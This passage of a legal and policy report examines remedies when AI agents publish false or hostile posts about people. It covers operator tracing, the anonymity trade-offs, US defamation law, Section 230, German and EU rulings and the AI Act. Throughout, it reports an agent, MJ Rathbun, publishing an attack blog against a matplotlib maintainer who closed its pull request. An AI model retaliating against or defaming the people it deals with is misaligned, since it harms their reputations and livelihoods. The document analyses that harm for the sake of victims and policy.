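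Platforms could reduce the burden by limiting how often unidentified accounts can post instead of blocking them. Doppelganger's network published about 150,000 posts in three days from more than a thousand accounts. If unidentified accounts could post only ten times a day, the same output would require about 5,000 accounts. Few ordinary users would notice the limit, but it would not stop a single agent from publishing one false post.

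Platforms may also be unwilling to act because, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They suggest removing non-compliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores, but warn that governments could misuse such powers against platforms they dislike.

The objection is weaker for agents that cause harm nobody intended. If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, the attack came out of an experiment and they did not want to hurt anyone. Such an operator might well register an agent if registration were routine, and a complaint could then reach them within minutes. But this operator had deliberately kept the agent separate from their identity, so they might have avoided a register too.

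Imperfect tracing could still deter some attackers. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an attacker with a 1% chance of losing $10,000 faced an expected cost of $100 per attempt. A 5% chance would raise that to $500, which is what the attack cost when people did all the work. But this would deter only attackers who could be punished, which may not include a foreign state's employees.

### The cost to anonymous speech

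The same records that expose an attacker can expose anyone else who uses an agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to book a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of visits to airline websites would reveal much less than those instructions. If several services could link an agent's activities to one another and to its user, they could build a detailed profile of that person.

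Tracing agents to their operators carries greater risks when the speech is political. Many targets of the operations in China and Iran were critics of their governments, and some critics rely on pseudonyms for safety. A dissident might use an agent to translate posts or disguise a recognisable writing style. A public register that named the human behind each agent would give the security services a list to search. Adler and colleagues fear that institutions overwhelmed by AI accounts could resort to systems that tie everything people do online to their legal identities. They cite a 2024 proposal by Chinese authorities to link online activity to legal identities.

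Some designs avoid much of this. Flanagan notes that an agent can prove it has permission to do something without revealing who gave the permission. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let websites tell wanted bots from unwanted ones and limit their traffic without tying a request to a specific sender. This protects the dissident, but also someone who uses an agent to ruin a neighbour's reputation. No design can make a user untraceable to everyone and still let a victim identify that user.

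As a compromise, a provider or registrar could hold the operator's name in confidence and release it only under a court order. Most users would remain anonymous to the public, and a victim with a good case could still get a name. But hackers could steal the stored names, and the protection would depend on how good the courts are. The Chinese police unit that filed thousands of complaints about one critic's posts could also request names.

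## Law, platform rules and remedies for the person attacked

A victim who identifies an agent's operator must still show that the operator, or someone else, is legally responsible for what the agent published. Court rulings on AI and defamation mostly concern chatbots and search summaries, so applying them to an agent's post takes some inference. An operator who lets an agent publish unsupervised probably has a weak defence if the agent falsely accuses a private individual. Finding the operator and enforcing a judgment may be harder than proving liability.

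### A claim over a post that nobody ordered

A defamation plaintiff in the United States generally has to prove that a factual claim about them was untrue and damaging to their reputation, that it reached somebody else, that the defendant was at fault, and that it caused harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*. Suppose an agent falsely claims on its public blog that a volunteer maintainer takes secret payments to block rival companies' code. The operator neither asked for the post nor read it.

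Falsity is fairly simple to show here, because the agent made a factual claim that project records and other reviewers could help to disprove. Publication requires only one reader besides the target. Under American common law, a person can publish something through carelessness as well as on purpose, so an operator who gives an agent a blog and tells it to post without asking has probably published the post, even if they argue that only the agent did.

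Fault is the hardest element to prove. A private individual usually has to show negligence, meaning the operator took less care than a reasonable person would have. The maintainer could point to a combative persona file and the lack of any review. The operator could reply that nobody would have expected an attack, though that excuse has weakened since the matplotlib case made the news.

A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An operator who never read the post did not know what it said. A commentator in The Daily Record (2025) asked whose mental state counts when the AI is fairly autonomous. A written complaint with evidence can partly solve this problem, because an operator who then leaves the post online can no longer plead ignorance.

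The maintainer also has to show harm, such as a lost job. Some states presume harm when the accusation is especially serious. Tennessee does not, but it accepts evidence of humiliation or emotional distress in place of financial loss.

### Opinions and hostile truths

Many smears would fail this test because they contain no sufficiently damaging false statement of fact. In the attack on Shambaugh, American courts would probably treat "It's insecurity, plain and simple" as an opinion about his motives. The comparison of the two speed-ups was misleading, but its figures were real. Some American courts allow claims over a false impression created by true facts, but these claims are harder to win.

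Shambaugh told Weiss that some of the damaging parts were technically true but would have reflected badly on him only if the author had been a person. He said it would be wrong to reject a human contributor for belonging to a certain group, and he wanted people to remain free to complain about such rejections.

With little effort, an agent could search someone's history for every embarrassing true fact and publish the worst of them without defaming the person. Harassment or privacy law might cover repeated messages or a published home address, but probably not a single hostile article based on public records.

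### Operator, provider, software maker and host

An agent isn't a legal person, so the victim has to sue a person or company. In *When AI Speaks for Itself*, an article that discusses the matplotlib case, the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones expects liability to fall on those who deploy agents. The victim may also be able to sue others.

| Possible defendant | Best argument against them | Main obstacle |
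|---|---|---|
| Operator | Chose the persona, the tools and how closely to supervise | May be anonymous, poor or abroad |
| Provider of the model | Its model composed the words | Did not choose to publish them, and may not know where they went |
| Maker of the agent software | Shipped unsafe default settings | Had no part in this post, and operators can change the settings |
| Host of the blog | Kept the post online after a complaint | Strong legal protection in the United States |

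In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a website, or a user of one, as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". Courts have applied it even to hosts that knew a statement was false and left it up. A site that only stores an agent's blog is therefore almost certainly safe from a defamation claim.

The provider's position is less clear, because Section 230 doesn't protect anyone who helped to create the content, and the provider's model generates the text. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes the Bouck ruling, which allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The ruling came at an early stage of the case and doesn't bind other courts. An operator might also claim Section 230 protection by arguing that the model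 supplied the words. That argument looks weak if the operator wrote the persona file, but courts would have to decide how much such a file contributes to the content.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for users' content only if the host doesn't know the content is illegal or acts quickly once it does. Hosts must also provide a way to report such content. A well-documented complaint therefore puts legal pressure on a European host that it would not put on an American one.

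Some legal scholars doubt that rules about individual statements suit agents. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), an analysis of the matplotlib case, distinguishes responsibility for a statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce harmful statements, and suggests that the latter may fit better when no human decided what the agent would say. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, distinguishes three kinds of case: a person uses an agent purely as a tool, the two plan together, or the agent drifts off by itself. If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, the matplotlib attack looks like drift. But to show which category applied, a victim would need the agent's logs, which the operator holds. Holding operators responsible for running the system would avoid much of this difficulty.

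In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously by AI, Claims Journal (2026) reported. A victim could then sue the firm itself, but a judgment would be worth little if the firm had no money or insurance.

### What the chatbot cases decided

| Case | What the AI allegedly said | Outcome or latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
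| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host had faced an embezzlement accusation | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist had joined the January 6 riot at the US Capitol | The parties settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | The judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state attorney general had sued a solar company | A federal judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026 |

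Walters's case was weak for reasons that might not apply to an agent's post. The only reader was a journalist who knew that ChatGPT makes things up and established within 90 minutes that it had done so. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, explains that the court also found no evidence of negligence and credited OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. The ABA Journal reported that he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction or retraction.

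A chatbot answers someone who chose to ask, usually alongside a warning that it can make mistakes. An agent can publish its accusation on the open web, where people who have never seen such a warning will find it, and send the link to the target's colleagues. An operator who checked nothing also can't point to precautions like those OpenAI had taken. However, a blog openly labelled as AI-run might benefit from some of the same reasoning if a court treated the label as a warning.

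In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge declined to follow Walters at such an early stage (Adams, 2026). She noted that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas she had to accept Starbuck's allegations for now. Delaware law also doesn't require that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck says he first complained publicly to Google in December 2023, and that its legal department received two letters before the first of the 22 statements in his lawsuit. Proof that the people responsible knew about these falsehoods and did nothing would be evidence of actual malice.

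This is a low bar, because Adams had to decide only whether Starbuck could conceivably win. Google's AI reportedly generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and another that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Adams left open the possibility that the first statement was true. Chatbots often generate false details of this sort, so Starbuck will probably need better evidence. The ruling still shows that a case may survive a disclaimer long enough for the plaintiff to demand internal documents. Google's motion did not rely on Section 230.

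Wolf River has the clearest evidence of harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure and says it lost specific business. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading Google's results. Wolf River estimates its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

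Meta settled with Starbuck and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its AI, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The same article reports that by autumn 2025 no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. A private person who attracts less publicity might not get such a settlement.

### German orders that do not require fault

German law can help a victim who mainly wants the accusation to stop. A court can forbid someone to repeat an unlawful statement without finding them at fault, so it doesn't matter that no person intended the post.

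The German case closest to an agent's blog concerned @grok, an X account whose posts are written by a model. In September 2025, a Hamburg court held xAI, which operates the account, responsible for a false statement because xAI had adopted the posts as its own by presenting them there (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court also rejected the idea that readers would not take posts as factual if an AI wrote them. By this reasoning, the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun would be responsible for its blog even without having read it. But xAI ran both the account and the model, so the court did not have to decide whether responsibility lies with an operator or a separate model provider.

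In May 2026 a Munich court, LG München I (2026), reached a similar result about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Some overviews had linked two publishing companies to scams, although none of the cited pages did. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements, so the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts did not apply. It added that Google could have compared the overviews with their sources once the publishers complained. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that Google said it would appeal.

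Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court declined to attribute AI search summaries to the search engine's operator, because users understand them as summaries of other websites. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), considers the Berlin view closer to traditional European internet law. But the Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so it may not conflict with Munich's approach to reputations. Neither ruling would help an agent's operator much, because the operator of a blog isn't running a search engine.

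### Disclosure and manipulation rules

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious, and synthetic text, images, audio and video must carry machine-readable marks, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

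Article 50 also requires deployers, the people or organisations using an AI system, to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. It may not cover hobbyists, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. MJ Rathbun's operator, who described the agent as a social experiment, might have argued that this exclusion applied.

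The label would not have prevented the attack, since the agent already identified itself as an AI. The Act also offers the victim little. The Munich court noted that it provides only for a complaint to the market surveillance authority, in addition to any remedies under other laws. A separate provision bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. That could apply to a fake-persona campaign, but it would be hard to apply to one false blog post.

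The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including manipulation through fake or automated accounts. In its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025, Meta reported one coordinated network that it had removed for targeting the European Economic Area. These duties address campaigns, and a single smear would rarely qualify as a systemic risk.

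American state laws on bots are narrow. California's, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It could cover an undisclosed AI swarm promoting a candidate, but not an agent that attacks a programmer without hiding that it is an AI. Utah's disclosure law mainly concerns businesses that use AI to deal with consumers.

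### Platform and project rules

According to HIIG, Matplotlib had only recently begun to require a human behind each contribution when the agent, MJ Rathbun, submitted its pull request. The rule protects the maintainers' time and gives them somebody to question about the code, but it applies only to contributions. Enforcing it set off the attack, and although the project could close the pull request, it had no power over the agent's blog.

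GitHub has wider powers because it controls the accounts. Its terms have long let people run a "machine account", provided that a human accepts the terms for it and takes responsibility for what it does. A human is therefore formally responsible for an agent on GitHub, but the company may know only that person's email address, which other users can't see.

Shambaugh wants rules that require AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, make operators liable, and oblige platforms to enforce the rules. He told Weiss that safeguards are needed at every level, from the AI laboratories to the agent software and the operators. Platform enforcement seems the most useful of these measures for a victim, because a platform can suspend an account even when nobody knows who runs it.

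### What a target can do

A target should first save the full page with its address and date, the surrounding discussion and the account's public activity, because the operator or the agent can delete a post at any moment. The publishers in Munich used dated emails with copies attached and a printout of a whole results page to convince the court that the overviews had appeared. Evidence of harm is just as important. Wolf River could cite individual contracts, whereas Walters had no loss to show.

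A report to the host or platform costs little, but the response can be slow. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and sent them to an online form. Eight days later a search still produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Google's overviews eventually changed, and one included a warning not to confuse a publisher with a dubious company. The complaint may have contributed, though Google attributed the change to machine learning. Reporting fake accounts achieved little in the NATO-commissioned test, which did not cover complaints about individual smears.

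If the operator can be reached, a written request for a retraction can put them on notice and, in states such as Georgia, preserve a claim for punitive damages.

Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his own account, hoping to counter the agent's version. A few days later he judged that this had worked "for now". His reply had unusual advantages, including a public record that readers could check and a story that journalists wanted to cover. A less prominent person who replies publicly could draw attention to an accusation that hardly anyone had seen. If only an employer has received the accusation, sending the employer the evidence privately is probably safer than a public rebuttal. The experiments on false accusations suggest that even a good correction may leave some of the damage.

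Removal from search results can help when the post itself stays online. People in the EU can ask a search engine to stop showing a page in searches for their name. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they don't first need a judgment against the website if they can show that the information is manifestly inaccurate. Anyone with the link can still open the page after it is removed from those results. The right doesn't extend to companies, and Americans have no equivalent general right.

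A lawsuit is the strongest remedy but usually the slowest. The Munich publishers got their order, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation, almost four months after their first legal letter. Starbuck got past Google's first motion nine months after he sued, and Wolf River and Google spent seven months disputing which court should hear their case. Shambaugh told Weiss that a couple of years is too slow when one person can use agents against many targets. Few private individuals could afford such a lawsuit.

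### An anonymous operator abroad

An American victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order companies to identify the defendant. Shambaugh said the likely route in his case was a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, then another to Google, and so on until a name appeared. Courts don't grant such requests automatically, because the law protects anonymous speech. Delaware, for example, first requires the plaintiff to produce substantial evidence for the claim. If one company in the chain is abroad or has kept no records, the search may end there.

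Courts can sometimes hear cases against foreign operators. The Hamburg court accepted the case against xAI because the post was in German, addressed German users and attacked a German association, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains. The same argument could apply to an unknown person abroad who attacks a German. But while a fine threatens xAI because the company has a business to protect, it has little effect on someone nobody can find. Even if the victim learns the attacker's name, they might need a foreign court to enforce the order. American courts, for instance, won't enforce a foreign defamation judgment that falls short of American free-speech standards.

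The victim then has to rely on companies that did not write the post. A European host that ignores a justified complaint risks liability, while an American host can usually leave the post up without being liable. If the operator runs the agent and the blog on their own server in a country that won't cooperate, a victim in the EU can still try to have the page removed from search results for their name, but a victim in the United States may be able to do little except reply publicly.
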